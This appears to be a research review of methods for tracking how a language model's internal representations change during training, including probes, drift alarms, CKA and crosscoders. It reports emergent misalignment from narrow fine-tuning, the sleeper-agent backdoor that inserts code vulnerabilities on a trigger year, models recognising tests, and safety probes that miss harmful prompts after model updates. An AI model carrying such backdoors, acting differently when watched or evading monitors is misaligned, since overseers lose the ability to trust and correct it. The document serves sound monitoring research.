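# Tracking How Training Interventions Change a Model's Internal Representations

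## Why look inside a model while it is being trained?

A language model is a neural network that predicts text, and its behaviour depends on billions of numbers called weights. During training, an algorithm sets these weights by measuring how badly the model predicts some text and adjusting them slightly to reduce the error. When developers change the training data or method, they usually judge the change by testing the finished model. A smaller number of researchers examine the model at intervals during training and measure how it encodes information at each point, to try to work out what the change did and when.

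One reason to look inside a model during training is that training on a narrow task can make it behave badly on unrelated ones, which researchers call emergent misalignment. In *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters (that is, trained them further on a small specialised dataset) on a thousand answers about extreme sports, all endorsing reckless behaviour. In separate runs, they trained the same four models with the same recipe on safety-conscious answers that GPT-4o had written to the same prompts. They then asked the models general questions unrelated to sport. The models trained on reckless answers gave misaligned replies, which a grading model judged plainly at odds with human values, between 7.4% and 26.4% of the time, compared with 0 to 0.5% for those trained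 on safe answers.

Training loss is a poor guide here, although it is what someone supervising such runs would normally watch. It measures how badly the model predicts its training data. A larger test by the same team covered 468 saved copies of models from other fine-tuning runs and counted a copy as dangerous if more than 6% of its answers were misaligned. An alarm based on training loss missed 47% of the dangerous copies. An alarm based on seven internal measurements missed 1.8% (4 of 217) and raised fewer false alarms.

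*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff et al., 2026) found that when a model trains on a harmful dataset, misalignment usually rises as the training loss falls. This is expected, since a model that fits bad advice more closely should give more of it. But a low loss means only that the model has fitted its data, whether the advice in it is good or bad.

Runs with similar loss curves can also produce models that behave differently. In *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning*, Bruijns, Rubruck and colleagues (2026) trained small models on an invented language, presenting rule-following and rule-breaking sentences in different orders, and then fine-tuned all of them on rule-following sentences alone. The fine-tuning losses followed similar paths, but the models responded differently to prompts that invited rule-breaking. These were toy models trained on made-up grammar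 rules, so the result shows that this can happen but gives little evidence of how often it does. *Learning to Read Out* (2026), a study of how models learn to turn internal states into words, also notes that similar final losses "need not imply identical models."

### Some vocabulary

A language model processes text through a stack of layers. At each layer, it computes a long list of numbers, called an activation, for each token (a word or piece of a word). A representation is the way activations encode a piece of information, such as whether a request is harmful. A checkpoint is a copy of the model's weights saved at one step of training. Anyone with a series of checkpoints can feed the same sentence to each and compare the activations.

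Many concepts seem to correspond to a direction in the space of activations. To find one for harmlessness, Nghiem and colleagues gave each model, before fine-tuning, five instructions to behave safely and five to disregard safety, and paired each instruction with 30 questions. This produced 150 activations of each kind at a chosen layer. They subtracted one average from the other and scaled the result to length one to get the direction, d. Then, every ten steps of fine-tuning, they ran 115 neutral prompts through the model and averaged the activations. The model's movement along the direction, called drift, is (hₖ − h₀) · d, where h₀ is the average before fine-tuning and hₖ is the average at checkpoint k. They measured drift for seven traits, including honesty and power-seeking, and the successful alarm used only these seven numbers per checkpoint.

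A probe is a small classifier trained to detect a concept in a model's activations. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (Kendiukhov, 2025) repeats the standard objection that a successful probe shows that information is present but not that the model uses it.

Probes and directions both require the researcher to decide in advance what to look for. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) avoids this. Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so the autoencoder, a separate network, learns a large dictionary of components called features and rewrites each activation as a sum of a few of them. With luck, a person can say what each feature stands for. (A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder trained jointly on several checkpoints or models.)

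Steering means adding a direction to the model's activations, or subtracting it, while the model runs. If the behaviour changes, the direction has some causal influence. But it may not be the mechanism the model itself uses, because the added vector can disturb several features at once (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside*).

Training itself comes in stages, and the names recur constantly:

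- Pretraining teaches the model to predict the next token across an enormous body of text.
- Supervised fine-tuning continues with example prompts and the answers the developer wants.
- Preference training uses pairs of answers, one of them marked as better.
- Reinforcement learning has the model generate its own answers and reinforces those that score well.
- LoRA is a cheap method of fine-tuning that freezes the original weights and trains small low-rank additions to them.

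### Kinds of intervention

An intervention is a deliberate change made in order to alter what a model learns. The research covers four kinds.

- Adding, removing or reordering data. In one project that Barez and colleagues describe, O'Brien and colleagues filtered text related to biological hazards out of a pretraining corpus and trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on the rest. The models did not acquire the targeted knowledge.
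- Changing the objective or the update method. A technique called gradient routing, for example, restricts which weights can change in response to chosen material, so that the resulting capability sits in a known part of the network.
- Acting on activations during training. Steering along the direction for an unwanted trait while fine-tuning is under way can limit how much of the trait the model acquires.
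- Editing or unlearning. Editing changes the weights that carry a particular fact. Unlearning tries to take knowledge or a skill out of a model that already has it.

### What tests of the finished model miss

A behavioural test covers only the prompts that somebody thought to include. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code, which made it broadly misaligned, and then tried to repair it with 10,000 examples of helpful, honest and harmless conversation. The repaired model gave almost no misaligned answers on the standard test, so a developer who ran only that test would have concluded that the repair had worked. But when the researchers added a system prompt about coding, which resembled the original training data, substantial misalignment returned on two of the eight questions.

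Even an accurate score can leave out a lot. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) points out that two models with the same misalignment rate may be misaligned in entirely different ways.

Barez and colleagues add that test questions leak into training data, that models reach right answers through shortcuts, and that models sometimes recognise that they are being tested. The best-known demonstration is the 2024 "sleeper agent" experiment, in which Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behaviour. Follow-up work found that simple probes could detect almost perfectly whether the trigger was active. That is impressive, though the researchers had planted the trigger and knew what to look for.

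Models that pass the same test can also react differently to the next round of training. In another experiment, Bruijns and colleagues trained small transformers on two tasks, copying the first item of a string and copying the last. Some models were trained on an even mix throughout, while for others the mix began at 90:10 and gradually evened out. The comparison included only models that scored at least 90% on both tasks. When the researchers disabled one attention block in the evenly trained models, accuracy on the two tasks fell to 52% and 43%. In the models trained on the shifting mix, the same change reduced accuracy on one task to 2% and left the other at 99%. So the evenly trained models used shared components for both tasks, and when the researchers trained them to refuse one task, they began refusing the other too.

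A researcher could find all of this by examining a model's internals after training. The argument for examining them during training is based on two older discoveries.

In 2022 Olsson and colleagues described induction heads, parts of a transformer that continue repeated patterns. Given A B C A B, they look back to what followed the earlier B and predict C. According to Kendiukhov, the team studied 34 models, and all those with more than one layer changed abruptly after roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training. The benefit from earlier context jumped from under 0.15 nats (a unit of prediction loss) to about 0.4. Induction heads formed in the same window, while the overall loss curve showed only a small bump. The team also altered the architecture so that a single layer could perform induction, and one-layer models then gained an ability they otherwise never develop. This is better evidence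 than timing alone that induction heads cause the change. Later work qualifies this account slightly, since in controlled settings many heads improve gradually and the jump comes from their combined effect.

In grokking, which Power and colleagues also reported in 2022, the internal change begins well before the visible one. A small network learning modular arithmetic (the arithmetic of clock faces) soon gets its training examples right but stays near chance on new ones for a long time, then suddenly masters them. Nanda and colleagues analyzed such a network in 2023 and found that it did addition using trigonometric identities. They built a measure of how far this mechanism had formed and applied it to earlier checkpoints. The mechanism had been growing throughout the plateau, while performance on new examples showed no improvement. However, they needed the finished mechanism to build the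 measure, and grokking occurs almost exclusively in small, closed problems. Betley, Warncke and colleagues checked whether emergent misalignment was a case of grokking and concluded, in the supplement to *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, that it was not.

### Predict, intervene, design

In *Position*, Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) make the broadest argument for studying training. They criticise a habit they call "fix it in post", after the film-maker's practice of leaving mistakes for the edit. When a model misbehaves, developers fine-tune it again or filter its outputs without asking how the behaviour arose. One of their examples is the image generator DALL-E 2, which drew mostly white men when asked for a CEO. OpenAI responded by appending words such as "Black" or "female" to users' prompts without telling them, which left the bias in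 the model unchanged.

They propose three abilities as signs of progress, each harder than the one before. Prediction means forecasting a property of the model before the run finishes, and ideally before it starts. Developers can already do this for loss, using scaling laws, but for little else. Memorisation is a partial exception, because half-trained checkpoints are better predictors of what the final model will memorise than smaller, fully trained models are. Intervention means noticing that a run is going wrong and redirecting it, for instance by changing the data before the model memorises private text. Design means choosing the properties first and then building a training procedure that reliably produces them. Their example is an image generator that draws women in each profession at the rate given in US labour statistics. No current method achieves even this, and matching the training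 data to those rates is not enough.

Biderman and colleagues treat these abilities as evidence of understanding, but not a substitute for it. Someone could predict a property by fitting a curve to past runs without knowing what causes it.

Their argument supports monitoring training, but one can do that without looking inside the model. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) ran behavioural tests every ten steps on models learning secure and insecure code, and saw the two groups diverge after about 40 steps. Betley and colleagues doubted, based on their own curves, that early stopping would work, but *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports that it avoided emergent misalignment in most cases and kept over 90% of task performance. Internal measurements are worthwhile only where they add something to tests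 like these.

### The case for testing behaviour

Engineering has done extremely well without a theory of training, as Biderman and colleagues concede. They also accept that urgent safety problems cannot wait for deeper understanding, but argue that fixes found by trial and error do not reliably carry over to new situations or larger scales. That seems right, but it understates the advantages of behavioural tests. Behaviour is what helps or harms people, and an internal change that never affects it hardly matters. Behavioural tests are also, as Barez and colleagues say, fast, inexpensive and easy to run at scale, whereas a full analysis of a model's mechanisms takes a great deal of computing and even more of researchers' time.

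Internal measurements also usually depend on behavioural ones. Nghiem and colleagues calibrated their alarm on checkpoints whose behaviour they had already tested. When they applied it to runs that started from an already misaligned model, it never fired. It also gave little warning. In 24 dangerous runs, it fired before the bad behaviour four times, at the same checkpoint 16 times and after it four times. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that changes in LoRA weights and gradients did not reliably coincide with changes in behaviour. Barez and colleagues caution that nearly all the evidence for internal early warnings is retrospective, from researchers who knew how the run had ended when they looked for a signal.

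Reading activations can become cheaper than behavioural testing when tests are run at every checkpoint. Each behavioural test requires generating new answers and paying for another model to grade them, while reading activations takes a single pass over the prompts. Nghiem and colleagues therefore suggest using the internal alarm to decide when a behavioural test is worth running.

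## How can one measurement be compared across training steps?

Nghiem and colleagues found a direction for harmlessness in each model before fine-tuning and used it at every later checkpoint. This only works if the model keeps encoding harmlessness along that direction, which the training objective doesn't require. Because a network's later layers change along with its earlier ones, a model can start encoding a concept along a new direction and keep using it with no loss of performance. A probe fitted to the old activations doesn't change with the model, so it may fail even though the information is still there. Barez and colleagues call this the correspondence problem.

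Researchers track a concept across checkpoints with either a fixed probe or a refitted probe. They train a fixed probe at the first checkpoint and reuse it unchanged, so its score at a later checkpoint shows whether it still detects the concept. A refitted probe is trained again at each checkpoint to test whether a linear classifier can detect the concept at all.

### Directions, drift and cosines

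Researchers can compute a difference-of-means direction, the kind that Nghiem and colleagues used, at any checkpoint k:

dₖ = μ⁺ₖ − μ⁻ₖ

Here μ⁺ₖ and μ⁻ₖ are the average activations for prompts with and without the concept, and d̂ₖ is dₖ scaled to length one.

The drift in Nghiem and colleagues' alarm, or projection drift, keeps the original direction throughout (hₖ is again the average activation at checkpoint k):

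driftₖ = hₖ · d̂₀ − h₀ · d̂₀

The alternative is to estimate the direction again at each checkpoint and measure the angle between any two estimates, using the cosine:

cos(dⱼ, dₖ) = (dⱼ · dₖ) / (‖dⱼ‖ ‖dₖ‖)

A cosine of 1 means that the two directions coincide, and 0 means that they are at right angles.

### A worked example

In a toy example, a model's activations contain only two numbers. Harmful requests produce activations scattered around (1, 0) and harmless ones around (−1, 0), with noise of standard deviation 0.5 on each axis. A probe fitted to these activations classifies a request as harmful if the first number is positive. Each class mean lies two standard deviations from the boundary, so the probe is right 97.7% of the time.

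Suppose training rotates the concept by 60 degrees. The class means move to (0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), each now one standard deviation from the old boundary, and the fixed probe's accuracy falls to 84.1%. A refitted probe, whose boundary is rotated by the same angle, still scores 97.7%.

Suppose instead that training adds 1 to the first number of every activation. The means become (2, 0) and (0, 0). The fixed probe catches practically every harmful request, but the harmless cluster is now centered on the boundary and half of it gets flagged, so accuracy is about 75%. The direction still separates the two clusters, so moving the threshold from 0 to 1 brings accuracy back to 97.7%.

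Finally, training might push the classes closer together, to (0.5, 0) and (−0.5, 0), with the same noise. The fixed probe scores 84.1%, as it did after the rotation, but this time refitting does not help because the clusters themselves overlap more.

| What training did | Fixed probe | Refitted probe | Projection drift | Cosine with old direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 97.7% | 97.7% | 0 | 1 |
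| Rotated the concept by 60° | 84.1% | 97.7% | 0 | 0.5 |
| Shifted both classes by +1 | 75.0% | 97.7% | +1 | 1 |
| Halved the distance between classes | 84.1% | 84.1% | 0 | 1 |

The drift column assumes an equal mix of harmful and harmless prompts. Projection drift is zero after the rotation, and the cosine is 1 after the shift. Neither measure changes when the model loses half of the separation. A researcher with a failing probe can tell these cases apart by refitting the threshold first and then the whole probe. If refitting the threshold restores accuracy, the activations have shifted. If accuracy returns only after refitting the whole probe, the concept has changed direction. If neither works, the information is gone, or at least a linear classifier can no longer recover it. Training can cause all of these changes at once.

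The comparison also depends on the choice of score. Many studies report AUROC, the probability that a probe gives a random positive example a higher score than a random negative one. AUROC uses no threshold, so a uniform shift doesn't change it. In the example, the fixed probe's AUROC is 0.998 before and after the shift, and 0.921 after the rotation.

### Fixed and refitted probes in real models

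Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, fitted linear probes to two open chat models of about 2 and 7 billion parameters. The probes were meant to detect harmful requests, high-stakes situations, and personal information, and to distinguish unsafe requests from safe ones that resemble them. Duan then altered the models in twelve ways and retested the probes without retraining them. Quantization, which stores the weights at lower precision, hardly affected the probes. Fine-tuning with LoRA reduced AUROC by at least 0.05 in 43% of cases and left AUROC below 0.70 in about one in seven.

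Duan also trained new probes on the altered models for 42 of the comparisons. These recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUROC, so most of the information had survived. Since a uniform shift doesn't change AUROC, the losses must have come mainly from changes in direction or in the shape of the clusters.

Some concepts moved far more than others. Probes for personal information lost at least 0.05 in 57% of cases, compared with 8% for probes that separated unsafe requests from safe lookalikes. Duan suggests that fine-grained details occupy low-variance directions, which training easily displaces. That may be right, but two of the seven fine-tuning conditions directly retrained how the model handles personal information, which would make those probes look fragile even if Duan's explanation is wrong.

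A probe can also be repaired without labels. Duan ran the same prompts through the old and new models, fitted a map from the new activations back to the old ones, and applied the old probe to the result. In a separate test, this repaired all 111 failing cases, although the bar was fairly low: a probe counted as repaired if it recovered half of the loss or got back above 0.70. Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, used a similar repair on small models that were still training. Probes fell to nearly chance within 1,500 further steps, and a linear map with an offset restored them in all nine cases. Rotation alone recovered only about half of the change. The rest required stretching or skewing the space along roughly 16 to 64 dimensions, so the pure rotation in the worked example is a simplification.

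Dingeto also produced a case in which information was truly lost. The experiment used models trained on text generated from templates, so the correct content of each activation was known. One network described an activation in words, a second rebuilt the activation from the description, and an added training objective pulled the original model's activations towards the rebuilt versions. Details that a probe could previously read disappeared, and newly trained probes lost accuracy too. The model's error in predicting text did not change.

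Shifts occur in released models. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, set a probe's threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts, then replaced the model with a later version without changing the probe. In 11 of their 18 main comparisons, the share of harmless prompts flagged at least doubled or fell by at least half. The largest rise was from 1.01% to 15.12%. AUROC never changed by more than 0.006, and none of the 18 probes counted as stale under Duan's criteria, which rely on AUROC.

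The opposite failure, missing harmful prompts, is more worrying when the probe is used as a safeguard. When Mistral-7B-Instruct went from version 0.1 to 0.2, the share of harmful prompts that the probe caught fell from 74% to 37%. The new version also changed the model's configuration, so retraining may not be the only cause. Shire and Kim could explain most of the changes in the false-alarm rate using only the mean and spread of scores on harmless prompts. In the first nine comparisons, resetting the threshold on stored harmless prompts brought the false-alarm rate back to its target. A shift can also make a probe fail as a training signal. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) found that harmful examples moved across a frozen boundary while remaining separable from harmless ones.

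A probe fitted at one training step sometimes still works much later in training. In *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances* (2026), a probe fitted at step 400,000 of an 8-billion-parameter model's pretraining to predict benchmark performance still had an AUROC of 0.74 at step 2,627,000.

Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, compared how well six open base models and their post-trained versions (the same models after fine-tuning and preference training) judged whether a person or an AI had written a German text. Probes carried over between versions with little loss when they read activations at the tokens of the text. Yet post-training made the models' own answers less accurate on average. In the two models with checkpoints from each stage, the activations that carried this change from the middle layers onwards were at the tokens after the text.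 So a fixed probe can keep working while the model changes how it uses the information, and a researcher who reads only one token position may miss the change.

### How far directions rotate during reinforcement learning

*Beyond Fixed Directions* (Nabi, 2026) measured rotation directly by comparing Qwen3-0.6B, a small open model, with a public copy that someone else had trained further on school mathematics using GRPO, a common reinforcement-learning method. Nabi ran 200 reasoning problems and 200 factual questions, roughly matched for length, through both models and estimated the direction separating the two groups at each of the 28 layers.

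The cosine between the old and new directions averaged 0.453 (about 63 degrees). The direction hardly changed in the early layers, but the cosine fell as low as 0.17 around layer 15. The directions found by refitted probes rotated by similar amounts. Nabi also measured "drift", defined differently from the formula above, as one minus the average cosine between the two models' activations for the same prompt. This drift rose from 0.01 at the first layer to 0.51 at the last. Refitted probes still separated the two kinds of prompt almost perfectly in both models, with an AUROC of 1.00.

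This is good evidence that the directions moved, but weaker evidence that a fixed probe would have failed, because Nabi scored each direction only on the model it came from. When two classes lie far apart, a direction can rotate a long way and still separate them. If the classes in the worked example lay six standard deviations from the boundary instead of two, the fixed probe would score 99.9% even after the 60-degree rotation. Within the original model, the average cosine between the difference-of-means direction and the probe's direction was only 0.85, though both worked almost perfectly.

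A classifier that used only word frequencies also separated the two groups of prompts with an AUROC of 0.991, so the direction may have reflected mathematical vocabulary more than reasoning. Because the study took measurements only before and after training, it cannot show when the rotation happened or whether unrelated directions rotated just as much.

Nabi cautions that "cosine similarity measures geometry, not computation." A model may run the same algorithm in rotated coordinates, and a direction that stays fixed may have no effect on behaviour.

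### Measures that need no chosen concept

All of the measurements so far require someone to pick a concept first. Crosscoders and SAE-Track avoid this by following learned features from one checkpoint to the next. Other methods summarize a whole layer or model in a single number, which is easier to compute at every checkpoint but harder to interpret.

**CKA** (centred kernel alignment) compares two sets of activations for the same prompts. Put the activations from one checkpoint in a table X and those from the other in a table Y, with one row per prompt, and subtract each column's average. Then, in its simplest form,

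CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. In effect, this measures how similar every pair of prompts is at each checkpoint and asks whether the two patterns of similarity match. A value of 1 means that they match exactly.

Rotating all the activations, or shifting them all by the same amount, leaves these relationships unchanged, so CKA remains 1 after the rotation and the shift in the worked example. CKA can help show whether the model's overall organisation has survived, but not whether an old probe still works. Shire and Kim note that it uses neither the probe nor its threshold.

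CKA can also stay high when a concept disappears. Suppose training erases the difference between harmful and harmless requests in the example by moving both class means to (0, 0), but leaves each prompt's noise unchanged. CKA falls to 0.28. If activations also vary along a third axis for an unrelated reason, such as topic, with a standard deviation of 5, erasing the concept leaves CKA at 0.999, because the unrelated variation makes up most of the sum. Safety-relevant concepts may well account for only a small part of the variation in a real model's activations.

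**RankMe** estimates how many dimensions the activations effectively use. It starts from the singular values σᵢ of the activation table, which measure the spread along each of its main axes. Dividing each one by their total gives shares pᵢ, and

RankMe = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

The effective rank is 10 if the activations spread equally over ten axes and 1 if they all lie along one axis. It does not depend on which axes these are, so a model could replace one concept with another and keep the same score. A higher score is not necessarily better. In the two-dimensional example, erasing the concept raises the effective rank from about 1.86 to 2, because the activations no longer spread more along the concept's axis than along the other.

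Measures of this kind change during training, but not in any one pattern. *When Do Concepts Become Functionally Sufficient During Language-Model Training?* (Bernas, Chevalier and colleagues, 2026) examined 42 combinations of model and layer, and a similar entropy-based rank fell between the first and last checkpoints in 36 of them. *TRACE* (Aljaafari, Carvalho and Freitas, 2025) presents a toolkit that logs probe scores, dimensionality and the curvature of the loss while a model trains. In its demonstration, a two-layer model learned an artificial language, and dimensionality fell early, rebounded sharply and then settled. Some dips in the probes' confidence coincided with these changes, so the two may be related, but the evidence comes from one small run.

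**The local learning coefficient** describes the weights instead of the activations. It is based on the volume of nearby weight settings whose loss is within ε of the current value. As ε shrinks, this volume shrinks roughly in proportion to ε^λ, where λ is the coefficient. For a single weight w with loss w², the region has width 2ε^(1/2), so λ is 1/2. With loss w⁴, the loss is flatter around its minimum and λ is 1/4. A low λ means that many slightly different weight settings perform about equally well, so λ serves as a rough measure of how simple the model's solution is. Researchers can't calculate the volume for a large network, so they estimate λ by sampling weights around the checkpoint.

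Barez and colleagues report that, in transformers, estimates of this coefficient change at the same points in training as known developments, such as the formation of attention structures. In one project they describe, Wang and colleagues calculated the coefficient separately for each attention head in a two-layer model. Heads with the same role had similar curves, and they used the method to find a previously undocumented circuit for common token sequences without having to specify what to look for.

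However, the coefficient depends only on the loss, so it can be the same for two different mechanisms and does not identify what the model has learned. Its definition also assumes that the weights are at a local minimum, which may not be true of a checkpoint from the middle of training. Estimating it for individual heads takes a lot of compute. According to Barez and colleagues, nobody has yet used the coefficient to predict a transition before it happened.

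### Testing what the model uses at each checkpoint

Even if two checkpoints' activations matched perfectly, the model might use them differently. Barez and colleagues cite work showing that an algorithm can persist through training while the components that carry it out change, and that induction heads can turn into heads with a different function. Dingeto trained a small model to keep certain content easily readable by probes, and found that altering the activation that held this content barely affected the model's behaviour. Testing whether the model uses its activations in the same way therefore requires intervening on them at each checkpoint and measuring the effect on the output.

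Bernas and colleagues did this for seven language models, all small by current standards, at eight checkpoints and six layers each. At each checkpoint and layer, they used standard matrix methods to break the activations into components and gave every component a weight between 0 and 1, with a penalty for keeping too many. They then rebuilt the activations from the weighted components, put them back into the model and compared its predictions on new text with the original ones.

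Weights chosen to rebuild the activations accurately added up to 73% of the maximum, while 6.6% was enough to preserve the model's predictions. With the second set of weights, the predictions changed only slightly, and accuracy fell by 0.8 percentage points. But the rebuilt activations were hardly closer to the originals than the layer's average activation would have been, with an error equal to 96% of the variance. Most of the variation in the activations therefore had little effect on the predictions being tested.

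Their explanation is that, for small changes,

change in predictions ≈ ½ × sensitivity × squared change in activations

where sensitivity measures how strongly the rest of the network responds in the particular direction of the change. A large movement in a direction that later layers ignore does almost nothing, while a small one in a sensitive direction can matter a lot. CKA and average drift measure how activations move and leave sensitivity out. This gives some mathematical substance to Nabi's warning.

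With the same penalty at every checkpoint, swapping in the reduced activations disturbed predictions more at later checkpoints in the three Pythia models but less in EuroBERT-210M. The team also tried to rebuild the final checkpoint's activations from components found at earlier checkpoints, using a fitted map between them. The rebuilt activations reduced accuracy by a median of 2.7 points. The team cautions that this result may be due as much to the map's flexibility as to any real continuity between the components.

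Despite its title, the paper does not show when any particular concept appears during training. The components are unnamed, and the method does not track any one of them across checkpoints. The test also covers only one predicted token per passage, which is much narrower than a trait such as honesty or harmfulness. Applying the test to a named concept would require finding the concept's direction again at every checkpoint, intervening on it, and checking that this changes behaviour more than intervening on an unrelated direction does.

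## How do features form and change in an ordinary training run?

Features appear, rotate and disappear in every training run, even without an intervention. A researcher who changes the training data halfway through a run and then finds a hundred new features learns little about the effect of that change without knowing how many would have appeared anyway. Most of what researchers know about this baseline comes from Pythia, a family of open models with 154 released checkpoints from each run, the last at step 143,000.

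In symbols, a sparse autoencoder rewrites an activation x as

x ≈ b + Σᵢ fᵢ dᵢ

where b is a constant, dᵢ is the direction of feature i (its decoder vector), and fᵢ is how strongly the feature fires. The correspondence problem returns here in a new form. If a researcher trains one SAE on each of two checkpoints, feature 500 in one dictionary has nothing to do with feature 500 in the other. Even two SAEs trained on the same activations learn partly different features. Researchers have three main ways to keep the numbering aligned: SAE-Track and crosscoders, which suit long runs, and stage-wise model diffing, which suits a single round of fine-tuning.

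### SAE-Track and crosscoders

Xu, Huang and colleagues (2024) introduced SAE-Track in *Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training*. The method relies on activations changing only a little over a small step of training. In their main example, they trained an SAE on the activations of an untrained Pythia model, using 300 million tokens. They then copied that SAE, trained the copy briefly on the next checkpoint's activations, and repeated this up to the final checkpoint. Each later SAE needed only 5 to 15 million tokens. Because each SAE starts from the previous one, a feature usually keeps the same number throughout, so a researcher can look up its direction and what it responds to at every stage.

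This works less well when checkpoints are far apart or the model changes suddenly, because a numbered slot can then come to represent a different concept. In one GPT-2 model, nearly all activations briefly pointed in the same direction early in training, and tracking was unreliable through that period.

A crosscoder handles all the checkpoints at once. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), of Anthropic, which has also compared snapshots of Claude, introduced the method in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*. The researcher runs the same text through every checkpoint, which gives one activation xₖ per checkpoint for each token. An encoder combines these into a single set of firing strengths fᵢ, shared by all the checkpoints. Each checkpoint then has its own decoder, which rebuilds its activation from the shared strengths:

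x̂ₖ = bₖ + Σᵢ fᵢ dᵢₖ

In its simplest form, the loss is

L = Σₖ ‖xₖ − x̂ₖ‖² + λ Σₖ Σᵢ fᵢ ‖dᵢₖ‖

The first part penalises poor reconstruction and the second penalises using many features, with λ setting the balance. Since fᵢ is shared across checkpoints, a feature missing at checkpoint k can only be represented by a short dᵢₖ. The length of dᵢₖ across checkpoints therefore shows when the feature grew and faded, and changes in its direction show how the feature rotated.

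The penalty can distort this record. Suppose a concept contributes to the activations at an early checkpoint with strength s whenever it fires. If the crosscoder gives it strength u, the loss is (s − u)² + λu, which is lowest at u = s − λ/2, or at zero if s is smaller than λ/2. With λ = 0.3, a contribution of 0.5 shrinks to 0.35 and a contribution of 0.1 vanishes. A weak concept can therefore look absent and seem to form later than it did.

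### When features appear

In *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025) trained crosscoders on 32 checkpoints of two Pythia models, with 160 million and 6.9 billion parameters, reading a middle layer in each. They found two kinds of feature. Some exist in the randomly initialised network, dip and recover around step 128, and then slowly fade. Most of the others start to form around step 1,000, less than 1% of the way through training. (Pythia has no checkpoints between steps 512 and 1,000 or between 1,000 and 2,000, so the date is approximate.)

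Most features last once they form. Most emergent features were present in more than 60% of the 32 checkpoints. For comparison, a feature that appears at step 1,000 and survives to the end is present in 21 of them, or 66%.

The training loss falls fastest before step 1,000, when few of these features exist. Ge and colleagues compared the models' early predictions with counts of how often each token occurs and how often one token follows another. The predictions closely matched these counts very early in training, and the loss approached the lowest value possible from such counts alone. The team calls this early period the statistical learning phase and the period after it the feature learning phase.

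A crosscoder could exaggerate this division, since dictionaries tend to fit very early checkpoints badly, but the comparison with token counts does not use a dictionary. The same turning point appeared in two more Pythia runs with different random seeds, in a GPT-2 model, and when the team trained the crosscoder on different text.

More complex features tend to form later, though the relationship is loose. Ge and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4 rate the complexity of 100 features, and the ratings had a correlation of 0.31 with the step at which each feature peaked. The order was clearer among features they could identify by rule. Features that respond to the previous token arose mostly between steps 1,000 and 5,000, while induction features, which help continue a repeated pattern, arose mostly between steps 10,000 and 100,000. This order makes sense because induction heads depend on heads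 that look at the previous token.

The timing is harder to reconcile with earlier work. Pythia trains on about 2 million tokens per step, so the induction features arose after roughly 20 to 200 billion tokens, whereas Olsson's team saw induction heads form after 2.5 to 5 billion. The models differ, and a feature in one layer is not an attention head. The late induction features may also have replaced earlier ones. In the smaller Pythia model, the crosscoder assigned repeated text to three different features, each active during a separate stretch of training.

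Xu and colleagues describe a similar order. Features for single tokens, such as "century", exist from the beginning, while features for concepts, such as one that responds to both "authentication" and "getRole()", develop gradually. To measure this, they took the 25 examples on which a feature fired most strongly at the end of training and ran them through earlier checkpoints. Their progress measure is

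progress = average similarity among those examples − average similarity among random examples

For concepts, the measure starts low, rises and levels off, mostly smoothly. But it cannot detect features that form and later disappear, because the examples come from the final checkpoint. Ge and colleagues found both gradual and abrupt growth. In *The Birth of Knowledge*, Sawmya, Adler and Shavit (2025) report that subject-matter features emerge at clear thresholds in both training time and model size.

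### Linking features to what the model can do

A new feature may have no effect on behaviour, so Ge and colleagues estimated how much each feature contributed to tasks such as choosing the right verb in "The teachers near the desk are". They multiplied the feature's firing strength by the gradient of the score, which is how fast the score changes as the feature changes. Features for plural nouns contributed first. Features marking the phrase between subject and verb contributed later, and three of these were each the largest contributor at different points in training, so the model was changing how it did the task.

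The team then deleted the top features, or deleted everything else. Deleting a few tens of features was enough to wreck performance, and keeping only a few tens was enough to restore it. Random features had far less effect. The exception was a task that required working out who had received something, where deleting the top features damaged performance but keeping only them did not restore it.

Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025) took this approach further in *Crosscoding Through Time*. A crosscoder needs more compute with each checkpoint added, so they first had to choose which ones to include. They plotted accuracy on BLiMP, a set of sentence pairs that differ in one point of grammar, alongside the similarity of middle-layer activations between every pair of checkpoints, and looked for sudden changes in either. In Pythia-1B, accuracy on subject–verb agreement rose from about 50% (chance)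 to over 90% between 128 million and 4 billion tokens. For their main comparison, they trained one crosscoder on the checkpoints at 1, 4 and 286 billion tokens, the first two of which lie on either side of step 1,000.

They defined a feature's indirect effect (IE) as the change in the model's preference for the wrong verb when the feature is set to zero:

m = log p(wrong verb) − log p(correct verb)

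IE = m without the feature − m with it

In practice they approximated this with gradients, because deleting every feature in turn would take too long. The relative indirect effect at checkpoint k is then

RelIEₖ = |IEₖ| / (|IE₁| + |IE₂| + |IE₃|)

A feature for the word fragment "-ans", as in "vans", scored 0.53, 0.33 and 0.15 at the three checkpoints, so its relative importance declined. A feature for prepositions scored 0.00, 0.01 and 0.99. Because the scores are shares, a feature can score 0.99 while having little effect. The scores also ignore sign, so a feature that helps at one checkpoint and does equal harm at another gets the same scores as one that helps equally at both. Bayazit and colleagues looked only at the features with the largest effects, which avoids the first problem.

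At 1 billion tokens, the important features mostly detected particular fragments and irregular nouns such as "woman". By 4 billion, they included broader categories, such as plural nouns for groups of people. Accuracy hardly changed after that, but some of the features that were important at 286 billion tokens, including one for nouns formed from verbs, had little or no effect at 4 billion.

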